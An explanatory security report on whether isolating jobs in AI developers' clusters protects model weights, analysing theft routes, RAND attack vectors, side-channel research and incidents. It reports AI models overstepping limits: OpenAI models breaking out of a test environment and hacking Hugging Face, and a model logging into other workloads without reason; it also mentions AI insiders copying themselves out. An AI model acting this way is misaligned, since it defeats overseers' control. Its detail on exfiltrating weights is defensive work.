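# Does isolating jobs inside an AI developer's own cluster protect its model weights?

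## What is job isolation, and what is it meant to stop?

Job isolation separates the programs running on a shared computer cluster so that an intruder who takes over one cannot reach the memory, files or network connections of the others. Cloud companies use it to keep their customers apart. AI developers also use it inside their own clusters, where programs that hold the company's most valuable models run next to programs that nobody has checked carefully. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that one compromised workload should not by itself open a way to the internet or to the company's other internal networks. OpenAI had earlier listed network and tenant isolation among six measures for protecting its models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

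### What a thief gains from the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained that thieves would want the weights because they condense all the expensive computing, training data and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids these costs and pays only for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

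The loss goes beyond money. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what.

The size of the weights helps a defender. While an engineer can memorize an architecture, a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so stealing them takes time and moves a conspicuous amount of data. RAND also noted that most people who use a model at work need its answers and don't need to read its weights freely. But the weights are rarely in only one place. A training job regularly saves copies of them, called checkpoints, and a forgotten checkpoint is worth as much to a thief as the copy under guard.

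### Why one cluster mixes so many jobs

A job is one program run on the cluster, often across many machines, under a user's or a service's identity. The best-known jobs are the long training runs that produce a named model, but they account for a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research. They estimated that final runs made up about 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but final runs were a minority of the spending at each.

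Counting jobs instead of dollars shows a similar pattern. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a mid-sized cluster that served a single language-model project, found that most jobs were small but large jobs used most of the processor time, as earlier studies of larger clusters had also found. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes two Meta research clusters far larger than any previously documented. So a developer's cluster probably holds a few very large jobs and many small ones.

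These jobs deserve very different amounts of trust. A main training run uses code that many people depend on and have reason to check. A small experiment may use code that a researcher wrote that afternoon, on top of packages from the internet. An inference job, which runs a finished model to produce answers, holds the weights while it processes whatever text its users send. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, act with whatever permissions they have been given. Evaluations can deserve even less trust, because testing whether a model can do something may involve letting it try to do it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. Afterwards OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes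 (sealed environments for running code) for workloads that execute model-written or otherwise untrusted code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still names sandboxed environments as the safeguard for the research stage.

Some untrusted jobs need direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest protection, lists the kinds of work that need such access: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). The last two are often experimental. The draft would confine all four to weight enclaves, which are isolated networks with very little else on them. On an ordinary research cluster, however, some half-tested code has to run with access to the weights, and isolating a job does not protect the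 weights from an attacker who is already inside that job.

The main reason not to give each kind of work its own cluster is cost. Cisco, which makes network equipment, writes in a post on shared AI clusters that dedicated clusters are simple to isolate but inefficient to run, because one group's processors stand idle while another group waits in a queue.

### The parts of a cluster

A researcher submits a job to the scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that decides which job runs on which machines. Each machine has several accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one machine, so the machines working on it must constantly exchange results over the fabric, a fast internal network. Much of that traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor.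 RDMA is fast because it skips the usual software, including software that might have checked the request.

The job reads its data from shared storage and writes its checkpoints there. The cluster's control software includes the scheduler's servers, the identity system, which establishes who each user is, and the fabric manager, which sets which machines may exchange traffic. Anyone who administers these can change the rules for every job at once. The cluster also has a link to the outside, through which software packages come in and results or stolen weights can go out.

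OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how one developer combined these measures. OpenAI ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using Kubernetes to manage jobs and role-based rules to limit what each job could do. It kept weight storage on private links to reduce its exposure to the internet. Access to that storage was temporary and required approval from more than one person. Outbound traffic could go only to approved destinations, and some higher-risk tasks ran behind an extra software barrier. These measures control identities, storage and outbound traffic, but none of them concerns traffic between jobs over the fabric. The description is two and a half years old, and OpenAI has changed a good deal since then.

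### How the boundaries work

InfiniBand, a type of fabric that NVIDIA sells, separates machines with partition keys. Each network adapter holds one or more keys, and the hardware drops traffic between machines that have no partition in common. A machine that uses RDMA to read another's memory must also present a separate key, or the adapter discards the request. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, even an intruder with full control of a server cannot override these checks, because they happen in hardware. NVIDIA is describing its own product, however, and the design relies on a central program, the subnet manager, to enforce policy across the whole fabric. Ethernet fabrics use virtual networks instead. The switches label each packet with its network and carry it only within that network. A data processing unit (DPU), a network card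 with its own processor, can enforce such rules even when an intruder controls the host. The crudest method is to reserve separate machines for separate groups of jobs. According to *Multi-tenancy*, part of the Kubernetes scheduler's official documentation, an attacker who escapes from a container (a packaged program with its own restricted view of the machine) then finds only that group's work on the machine. The documentation adds that a skilled attacker could still use permissions found there to reach other machines, since the control services remain shared.

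### Fabric isolation and full job isolation

People use "isolation" to mean two things. Fabric isolation means rules in switches or network adapters that stop one job's machines from reaching another's over the fabric. Full job isolation also gives each job its own identities, storage permissions, machines and outbound network rules.

Suppose an intruder controls a small experiment on a cluster where a frontier model is also training. Fabric isolation stops the experiment's machines from reading the training machines' memory. But if the experiment runs under the account of a researcher who is allowed to open the checkpoint folder, the intruder can copy last night's checkpoint from the storage system. The fabric rules can all work as designed and still not prevent this, because no traffic passes between the two jobs. Only a stricter storage permission, or running the experiment under an identity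 with fewer rights, would prevent it.

A conclusion about fabric isolation therefore may not hold for full job isolation. If thieves turned out to rarely come through the fabric, that would count against spending heavily on partition keys, but it wouldn't weaken the case for separate identities. Similarly, if a developer isolates its jobs fully and then contains an intrusion, its storage permissions may have stopped the intruder. In that case, the success is little evidence of whether the fabric rules it installed at the same time helped.

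The other layers of isolation also depend on authorisation. The Kubernetes documentation calls it the most important isolation in Kubernetes's control software, because teams that can modify one another's resources can disable every other policy, including network rules. By default, unless an administrator restricts them, all the workloads in a Kubernetes cluster can communicate with each other, and their traffic is unencrypted.

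### Customers and colleagues

Much of what engineers know about isolation comes from cloud computing, where it separates unrelated customers. Two customers have separate contracts, accounts and data, and neither has a legitimate reason to read the other's files. A boundary between them causes little inconvenience because their work almost never requires crossing it.

The Kubernetes documentation distinguishes teams inside one firm from customers of a software vendor. The vendor's customers have no access to the cluster, whereas colleagues often have direct access, trust each other to some degree, and run workloads that frequently need to communicate. At an AI developer, the training team writes a checkpoint, a second team fine-tunes it, and a third evaluates the result. All of them may use the same code, and quite possibly the same service accounts, and everything they share is a legitimate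 path through the isolation between their jobs.

The equipment also reflects its origins in keeping cloud customers apart. Cisco gives the example of a customer, Tenant A, running two training jobs at once on different servers. The virtual networks keep Tenant B out, but they don't separate the two jobs from each other because both count as Tenant A's traffic. Cisco describes enforcement by individual job as a direction for its architecture, "not a shipping feature". A developer can partly make up for this by treating each team or stage of work as a separate tenant, and Cisco mentions companies that divide testing from production this way. But if the developer is a single tenant on a rented cluster, the strong boundary surrounds the whole company, including both the weights and the half-tested code. Evidence that clouds keep their customers apart is therefore weak evidence that a developer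 can keep its own jobs apart.

### Which attackers, and how strong

Whether a defence is good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces from the 2024 study.

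| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation | What the system should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no prior access | Likely thwarts them |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, no prior access | Likely thwarts most |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Likely thwarts them |
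| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations (OC4) | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Likely thwarts most |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

The hedged wording in the last column is part of the definitions, and even SL5 does not guarantee security. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

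The scale covers insiders only from SL3. A company can fully meet SL2 without any particular defence against its own staff, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks at that level. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. The levels also apply to whole systems. RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get at weights, including bribery and break-ins, so no arrangement of jobs on a cluster is enough by itself to meet a level.

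### Four threats and an objection

A developer might hope that job isolation will stop four threats, which differ mainly in where the attacker starts. The first is an intruder who uses compromised experiment code to take control of a low-value job, then attempts lateral movement, which means spreading from there to other machines or accounts. The second is a malicious third-party package, which is outside software containing hostile code. It runs inside whichever job installs it, which could be either the experiment or the training run. The third is an insider, who starts with a working account and perhaps a legitimate reason to open the checkpoint folder. The fourth is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a model for dangerous abilities. It brings its own code and needs to use the model, but usually doesn't need to hold the weights.

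The objection is that a serious attacker would target cluster credentials rather than the boundary between jobs. These credentials are the keys, tokens or accounts that let their holder submit jobs, read storage or administer the cluster. An attacker with a researcher's credentials can read whatever that researcher may read, and one with an administrator's can rewrite the isolation rules. On this view, the effort should instead go into giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring two-party approval (a second person must agree to each grant of access), setting egress limits (caps on how much data can leave in a given time), or using confidential computing (hardware that keeps data sealed off even from the machine's operator).

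The strength of the objection depends on the kind of isolation. Fabric rules don't stop an attacker from using a stolen credential to open the storage directly. Full job isolation gives each job an identity with narrow rights, so a credential stolen from one job gives access to much less. An attacker with an administrator's credential can defeat both, unless another control limits what a single administrator can change.

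## Which routes to the weights does a boundary between jobs close?

To steal a model's weights from a cluster, a thief has to get code or an account onto it, reach the weights, read them, and get them out. Job isolation does very little at the first stage, because a boundary between jobs only matters once an intruder controls one of them. It affects the last stage only through the outbound network rules that come with full job isolation. Most of its value therefore has to come from the two middle stages, which a thief can get through by five main routes: reading a checkpoint from shared storage, running inside a job that already holds the weights, reading another job's memory over the fabric, escaping to the host on a shared machine, and taking over the scheduler or the storage service.

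### An example cluster

A developer's best model might have a 2-terabyte checkpoint, on a cluster where each machine has a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A byte is eight bits, so the link carries 50 gigabytes per second. Any machine with permission to read the checkpoint could copy all 2,000 gigabytes in 40 seconds.

That is the fastest case, because it assumes the storage system delivers data at the link's full speed. The machine also needs 2 terabytes of free space. At a quarter of that speed, the copy would take 160 seconds, which is probably still too little time for a person to read an alert and respond. The copy would still be inside the developer's network, and an egress limit could make moving it out take far longer.

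On this cluster the main training run occupies many machines and writes its checkpoints to shared storage. A researcher has also started a small experiment on a single machine, and an intruder has taken control of it.

### Reading a checkpoint from shared storage

This is probably the easiest route. A checkpoint is complete, sits in one place, and comes in a format that ordinary software can load. In a running job, the weights are split across several machines. A machine with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, holds at most 640 gigabytes, so the example model needs at least four such machines.

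Fabric isolation leaves this route open, while full job isolation closes it if the experiment's identity lacks permission to read the checkpoint. But the route stays open if someone has left a second copy in a folder the experiment can read, or if the experiment needs the weights, as a fine-tuning run does.

An intruder can also bypass file permissions by accessing a disk's raw blocks. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this against a protocol that lets machines use remote disks over RDMA. A user without administrator rights could insert messages into another program's connection and gain access to those blocks on a remote disk. The attack worked against the two most popular implementations of the protocol. The attacker had to share a physical network adapter with the targeted program, with no virtualisation separating them, but the researchers considered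 this arrangement common in private clusters.

Fabric rules between machines would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker and the abused connection were on the same machine. Giving each job its own machine might not be enough either, if the machine's operating system keeps a connection to the disks. It is safer for machines that run experiments to have no connection to the disks that hold the weights.

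### Running inside the job that holds the weights

Neither kind of isolation closes this route. A hostile package in the training code, or a flaw in the software that serves the model, puts the intruder inside the boundary with the job's own permissions. An intruder who controls only one of the job's machines may find only part of the weights in memory. But a training job must be able to reload its last checkpoint after a crash, so the intruder can usually use the job's identity to read the full weights from that checkpoint.

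Full job isolation still makes the last stage harder, because its outbound rules apply to the training job too. It can also reduce the number of jobs with access to the weights, if the developer uses it to remove access from jobs that don't need it.

### Reading another job's memory over the fabric

Fabric isolation exists to stop one accelerator from reading another's memory over the fabric they share. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) gives a detailed recent account of how such an attack might work. It considers a developer who runs a finished model on rented hardware, and assumes that the developer can trust its own software but nothing around it. Attackers may be on another machine or virtual machine in the same infrastructure, on someone else's accelerator that shares the fabric, or in the building with physical access to the server. The paper argues that an attacker in the second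 position could use the accelerator to read a peer's memory directly, without running any code on the victim's machine.

That would be a serious weakness, but they assumed it without testing it. Their experiments covered copies of an accelerator's memory taken within a server, and an emulated tap on PCIe, the link between a machine's processor and its accelerators. For the route over the fabric, they relied on *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), which demonstrated unauthorised memory access and forged messages on RDMA networks.

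The weakness in RDMA is therefore real, but the demonstrations cover only the network adapters that connect machines. They don't show anyone reading a neighbouring accelerator's memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between accelerators. The 2021 tool for forging messages worked on the Ethernet version of RDMA but not on native InfiniBand. A year later, Taranov and colleagues made forgery work on native InfiniBand for an attacker on the same machine as the victim's connection. An attacker on a different machine needed administrator rights there, and encrypting the link between the victim's machines would have defeated the attack.

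RDMA also exposes only the memory that a program has registered for remote access, which may not include all the weights. Mistakes can widen that access. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) lists misconfiguration, overly broad memory regions and leaked memory keys as ways for one tenant to read or corrupt another's data. Since RDMA skips software checks, the victim may not notice a fast copy made with a leaked key. The paper proposes moving the client software onto a DPU, which could issue short-lived keys with a narrow scope, but presents this only as a possibility. Fabric isolation adds a second layer of protection, because an intruder in the experiment can't use a leaked key if the network drops all traffic between the experiment and the training machines.

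NVLink needs its own rules. It joins 72 accelerators in the GB200 NVL72, one of NVIDIA's recent rack systems. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 belong to a single partition by default, so they could communicate with one another. The accelerator's driver applies a further check, so one job can't necessarily read another's memory. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* describes this check as a way to keep users' memory separate across machines. An administrator has to create the channels, and programs that depend on them fail safely, with a permission error, if they don't exist. NVIDIA says an administrator must also enable a Slurm plugin to separate jobs that share an NVLink network.

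The stronger option is to divide the rack into several NVLink partitions, which the switches enforce. NVIDIA writes that isolation through the scheduler and IMEX is often sufficient, and warns that changing partitions disrupts running work. The advice is reasonable for colleagues who trust one another's code. But an intruder who controls a machine might be able to tamper with the driver check running on it, a weakness that partitions enforced by the switches don't have. A developer who has to run untrusted code in the same rack as the weights therefore has good reason to accept the disruption, or to put the two in separate racks.

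Researchers have also leaked information between jobs that share accelerator hardware. The attacks in *NVBleed* (2025) used timing delays and traffic counters on NVLink, in one case across virtual machines. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, sent up to 31,000 bits per second between partitions of a single accelerator on a commercial cloud. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, reached about 8,500 bits per second between partitions of NVIDIA's GH200 chip. They also identified which language model a neighbour was running and estimated its prompt lengths to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that the leak was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection.

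None of these leaks is a practical way to steal a large model. Copying the example checkpoint would take about 60 years at 8,500 bits per second and about 16 years at 31,000 bits per second, and both rates require a cooperating program inside the job that holds the weights. But two infected jobs could use either channel to pass a storage credential, such as a 256-bit key, in a fraction of a second across a boundary that blocks their ordinary traffic.

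### Escaping to the host

When two jobs share a machine, an intruder in one may be able to take over the machine and then read the other's memory, files and keys. In April 2026 researchers showed that such a takeover can start from code running on a graphics card. Their attack, GPUBreach, corrupted the tables that the card uses to manage its memory, then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to gain full control of the machine, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. It worked with the machine's hardware protection against rogue devices switched on, whereas GeForge, a similar attack published at the same time, needed it off. The demonstration used an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*, so it doesn't establish that the attack works on data-centre accelerators such as the H100, which use a different type of memory.

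The *CLOAKLM* experiments are better evidence about this route than about the fabric. Jain and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that a machine outside the job can copy an accelerator's entire memory. But the 2023 paper demonstrated only the slow channel described above between partitions. Its tool for copying accelerator memory was a modified driver on the accelerator's own host, which an attacker could install only by controlling that host. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers with that control from their threat model, but their memory-copying experiment effectively shows what such an attacker could do.

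Jain and colleagues showed that raw memory can be enough to recover a model. They copied the memory of L40S accelerators and rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours, assuming that the thief knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. Common software for running language models makes rebuilding easier because it stores the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory. When the researchers scattered the weights across memory, rebuilding even 64 megabytes in the same time became infeasible. They acknowledge that this defence fails against an intruder who can read the machine's map of its memory, as someone in control of the host often could.

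Full job isolation limits the damage from an escape by leaving nothing valuable on the machine. Jain and colleagues point out that serving a large model at scale typically takes whole machines, so isolation is fairly natural for large models. Smaller models and early experiments are more likely to share machines. Even on a machine with no weights, an escape can help an intruder by giving them the administrator rights that some attacks on RDMA require. Fabric rules enforced in the switches keep working after the host is compromised, so they are worth having even when every job has its own machine.

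### Taking over the scheduler or the storage service

Every job depends on the scheduler and the storage service, so no boundary between jobs can fully cut a job off from either. An attacker who controls the storage service can read the checkpoint directly, and one who controls the scheduler can place a new job on the training machines or run one under an identity with access to the weights. The scheduler also increasingly sets the boundary between jobs. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* describes control software that works with Slurm to match each job's placement and isolation to the layout of the NVLink fabric. This makes isolation practical on a busy cluster, but it also means a compromised scheduler could remove the isolation.

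Full job isolation provides limited protection. It can keep experiments from reaching administrative interfaces and restrict the requests each job can make to the services it uses. But a job could still exploit a flaw in the part of a service that every job must use, and an attacker with an administrator's account wouldn't need such a flaw.

| Route | Does fabric isolation close it? | Does full job isolation close it? | What remains |
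|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a checkpoint from shared storage | No | Yes, if the job's identity cannot open the checkpoint | Forgotten copies, flaws beneath the file permissions, experiments that need the weights |
| Running inside the job that holds the weights | No | No, though outbound rules make removal harder | Almost the whole route |
| Reading another job's memory over the fabric | Yes, if the rules cover both NVLink and the network between machines | Yes, on the same condition | Configuration mistakes, and slow leaks where jobs share hardware |
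| Escaping to the host on a shared machine | No | Yes, if jobs with weights have their own machines | Administrator rights on the captured machine, useful for further attacks |
| Taking over the scheduler or storage service | No | Only in part | Flaws in the services themselves, and administrator accounts |

### What RAND's attack vectors suggest

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates how likely one operation by each class of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors, or ways of advancing a theft. Its scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so 1 means up to a 20% chance and 5 means more than 80%. A boundary between jobs is relevant to about 13 of these vectors. Eight are ways to get hostile code running, after which isolation limits the damage. The other five help an intruder who already has code running reach the weights.

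| RAND's attack vector | Where isolation matters | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which a patch exists | After entry | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | After entry | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual flaws unknown to the vendor | After entry | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Large-scale access to such unknown flaws | After entry | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
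| Existing flaws in machine-learning software | After entry | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | After entry | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that cause code to run | After entry | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside code built into the company's own | After entry | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | On the way to the weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
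| Expanding illegitimate access | On the way to the weights | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | On the way to the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Additional, less secure copies of data | On the way to the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | On the way to the weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The choice of 13 is a judgement, and the list could reasonably be slightly longer. It could include social engineering, which scores 5 from OC3 upwards, because narrow identities reduce what a deceived employee's account can open. Job isolation does little or nothing against most of the remaining vectors, which include break-ins, wiretaps and copying a model's behaviour through its answers.

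The ordinary parts of full job isolation address attacks that score highly. Expanding illegitimate access, which includes lateral movement, has a better than 80% chance of success for crime syndicates and all more capable attackers. Exposed credentials and forgotten copies also score highly, and the remedies are separate identities and strict storage permissions. Side-channel attacks, the category closest to the leaks between accelerator partitions, score only 1 for every attacker less capable than a state. None of the 38 vectors specifically covers reading memory over the fabric. The closest is incorrect configuration, which could just as easily undo the isolation itself.

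RAND's later work on protecting algorithmic insights fits this pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce network segmentation at level 3, which is meant to stop the first class of attackers that scores 5 for expanding access.

These numbers show how much an intruder can do against weak security, not how much isolation would help. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, and a frontier developer should do better. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but disagreed considerably about side channels, and most thought the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was highly uncertain. RAND also scored each vector separately, while a real theft would combine several.

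### One compromised experiment under three arrangements

Without isolation, the intruder on the example cluster can make a full copy of the weights in 40 seconds, because the experiment runs under the researcher's account, which can open the checkpoint folder. If the account lacked that permission, the intruder could look for another job with wider permissions on the same machine, a training machine that exposes too much memory, or a weakness in the storage service.

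Fabric isolation alone makes no difference to this intruder, who can still copy the checkpoint from storage in 40 seconds. It would start to matter once the developer removed the researcher's routine access to the checkpoint, because reading the training job's memory would then be one of the few routes left. A developer who can't do everything at once should therefore usually fix storage permissions first.

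Under full job isolation, the experiment has an identity that can read one dataset and write to one folder. It has a machine to itself and can send data only to approved destinations. The intruder gets the experiment's code, data and results. To reach anything else, the intruder would need a mistake in the permissions, a credential left in the folder, or a flaw in the scheduler or storage service.

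But if the experiment is a fine-tuning run on the frontier model, its identity needs permission to read the checkpoint. The intruder can then again copy the weights in 40 seconds, and only the controls on outbound traffic can prevent a complete theft. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many experiments load the weights. The developer can reduce that number by setting up a separate inference job, so that experiments that only need the model's answers can send their prompts there.

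## Does it contain compromised experiment code?

Isolation is most likely to protect the weights from an intruder in a job that never needed them, because the developer can remove that job's access without making the experiment harder to run. Experiment code can become harmful because an intruder tampered with it, because it installed a poisoned package, or because a language model wrote a program that does something nobody asked for. In each case, the harmful code starts with the permissions of its job, which are often far wider than the experiment requires.

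### How an experiment gets its researcher's permissions

A scheduler usually starts a job under the account of the researcher who submitted it. When the job tries to open a file, the storage service checks that account's permissions in the same way whether the request comes from code the researcher wrote or code an intruder inserted.

Researchers' accounts tend to have more permissions than any one experiment needs, because research is hard to plan. Someone who needed a checkpoint for a project in March may still be able to open it in June, and so may every small experiment they run that month. Engineers use the term "standing privileges" for permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone is using them. Jobs also carry keys and tokens for storage, databases and cloud services, often in their settings, where any code in the job can read them.

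An episode at OpenAI involved inherited permissions of this kind. In a post on the safety of long-running models, OpenAI described what happened when it replayed some earlier cases of misbehaviour to test a new monitoring system. A model working for one employee noticed that a resource was missing and, without a good reason, began logging in to other workloads in that employee's part of the cluster. It also tried to log in to other employees' workloads, but failed. OpenAI judged the episode low-severity. The boundary between employees held, but the model could move freely among one employee's jobs. If one of those jobs had held the weights, the boundary would not have kept the model away from them.

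The table lists what a hijacked experiment is likely to inherit, and what full job isolation would leave it.

| What the code can use | Why the job has it | What full job isolation would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Every file the researcher can open | The job runs under the researcher's account | One dataset to read and one folder to write to |
| Keys and tokens in the job's settings | They save the researcher from logging in to each service | Short-lived keys that work only for this job |
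| Shared code that other jobs run | Colleagues edit the same code | A copy that the job can read but not change |
| The scheduler | Many experiments start further jobs | Control over the experiment's own jobs only |
| Internal services that all jobs use | Experiments need software and data from them | A separate copy of the service, or a short list of permitted requests |
| Connections out of the cluster | Researchers download data and tools | Approved destinations, or none |

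Fabric isolation alone would leave all of these permissions in place.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with its model training jobs. The company confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts about it spread on Chinese social media. According to Fortune (2024), the posts described a trainee inserting code and altering parameters on a group of the company's machines. ByteDance did not accuse the intern of copying weights.

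The size of the damage is disputed. A message that circulated on WeChat claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). ByteDance called such claims exaggerated. It said that the sabotage had not harmed its commercial products or large language models, according to Courtroom Mail's *TikTok owner sacks intern for allegedly sabotaging AI project*, and that the intern had worked in a commercial technology team and never in its AI Lab. Futurism noted that some commenters on the company's statement didn't believe it.

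ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US11 million in damages from exintern who sabotaged AI project*. The claim is far below the rumoured loss, but it is only a rough guide to the damage because a company may not expect to recover its full losses from a former intern.

Whether isolation would have prevented the sabotage depends on which permissions the intern used, and the public accounts are vague about this. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* refers to unauthorised access to the company's language-model infrastructure. If the intern's account could change code or settings that other teams' jobs relied on, stricter write permissions would have stopped the sabotage. If the intern tampered only with their own team's jobs,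 isolation would have confined the damage to that team. Fabric isolation would probably have made no difference in either case, because someone who can edit a job's code doesn't need to reach its memory over the network.

Separate identities might also have shortened the investigation. Cybersecurity Help relayed a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. When every job runs under its own identity, the logs show which job changed a file, rather than only an account that many jobs share.

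Nobody stole weights in this case, but someone with the same kind of access could, because code added to a training job can read the job's checkpoint. Permission to change the code is therefore nearly as useful to a thief as permission to open the checkpoint folder. If a developer restricts the folder to ten people but lets the whole research staff edit the training code, anyone on that staff could still get at the weights.

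### The attacks on Ray clusters

The attacks on Ray came from outside, and the attackers got much closer to model weights. Ray is open-source software, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads a program's work across many machines. Its job interface ran programs without checking who had sent them. Anyscale says Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale therefore disputes that the missing check is a flaw, as SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reported.

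Many users put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from AI programs. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes a second wave of attacks by a different group, which may have begun as early as September 2024. By the time of that report, Oligo counted more than 200,000 exposed servers, though some were decoys set up by researchers and only a portion were confirmed to be vulnerable or already compromised.

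The second group mainly wanted processors for mining cryptocurrency, but it gained access to much more. Ray is built to run programs on many machines, so the attackers could use it to run theirs on every machine in a cluster, and one compromised cluster had more than a thousand. The attackers took database passwords from the settings of running jobs, including one that gave full control of a company's production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials and model weights on compromised machines. One server was connected to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, which the two described as all the company's work from several years.

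Oligo wrote that the attackers could have stolen the models, but didn't report that any were stolen. It sells protection against such attacks. The exposed servers it describes belonged largely to startups, research labs and companies running AI in the cloud. So the campaign is good evidence of what an intruder can reach on a badly protected cluster, but much weaker evidence of what thieves would find at a frontier developer.

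Requiring a login or keeping the interface off the internet would have kept these attackers out. Job isolation would have limited the damage once they were in. If each job had its own small Ray cluster with its own identity, the attackers would have spread only to that job's machines, and the keys they found would have given access only to what that job needed. Storage permissions could have blocked access to the shared drive. Fabric isolation would have done little where many jobs shared one Ray cluster, because the attackers were using Ray, which needs to communicate with all of its machines.

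A frontier developer is unlikely to put its scheduler on the open internet, but an intruder who controls an experiment is already inside the network. An internal service that accepts requests from everyone inside will accept the intruder's too. Ray's documentation tells users to enforce isolation outside the Ray cluster. On a cluster that runs untrusted experiments, this requires a boundary around each job as well as one around the company.

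### Why untrusted code has become routine

Language models have made untrusted code part of a developer's everyday work, so the danger isn't limited to an intruder tampering with an experiment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. When the task is to fix a bug or analyse a spreadsheet, an attempt often involves running code the model has just written. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes isolated virtual computers that, for some training and evaluation tasks, carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation.

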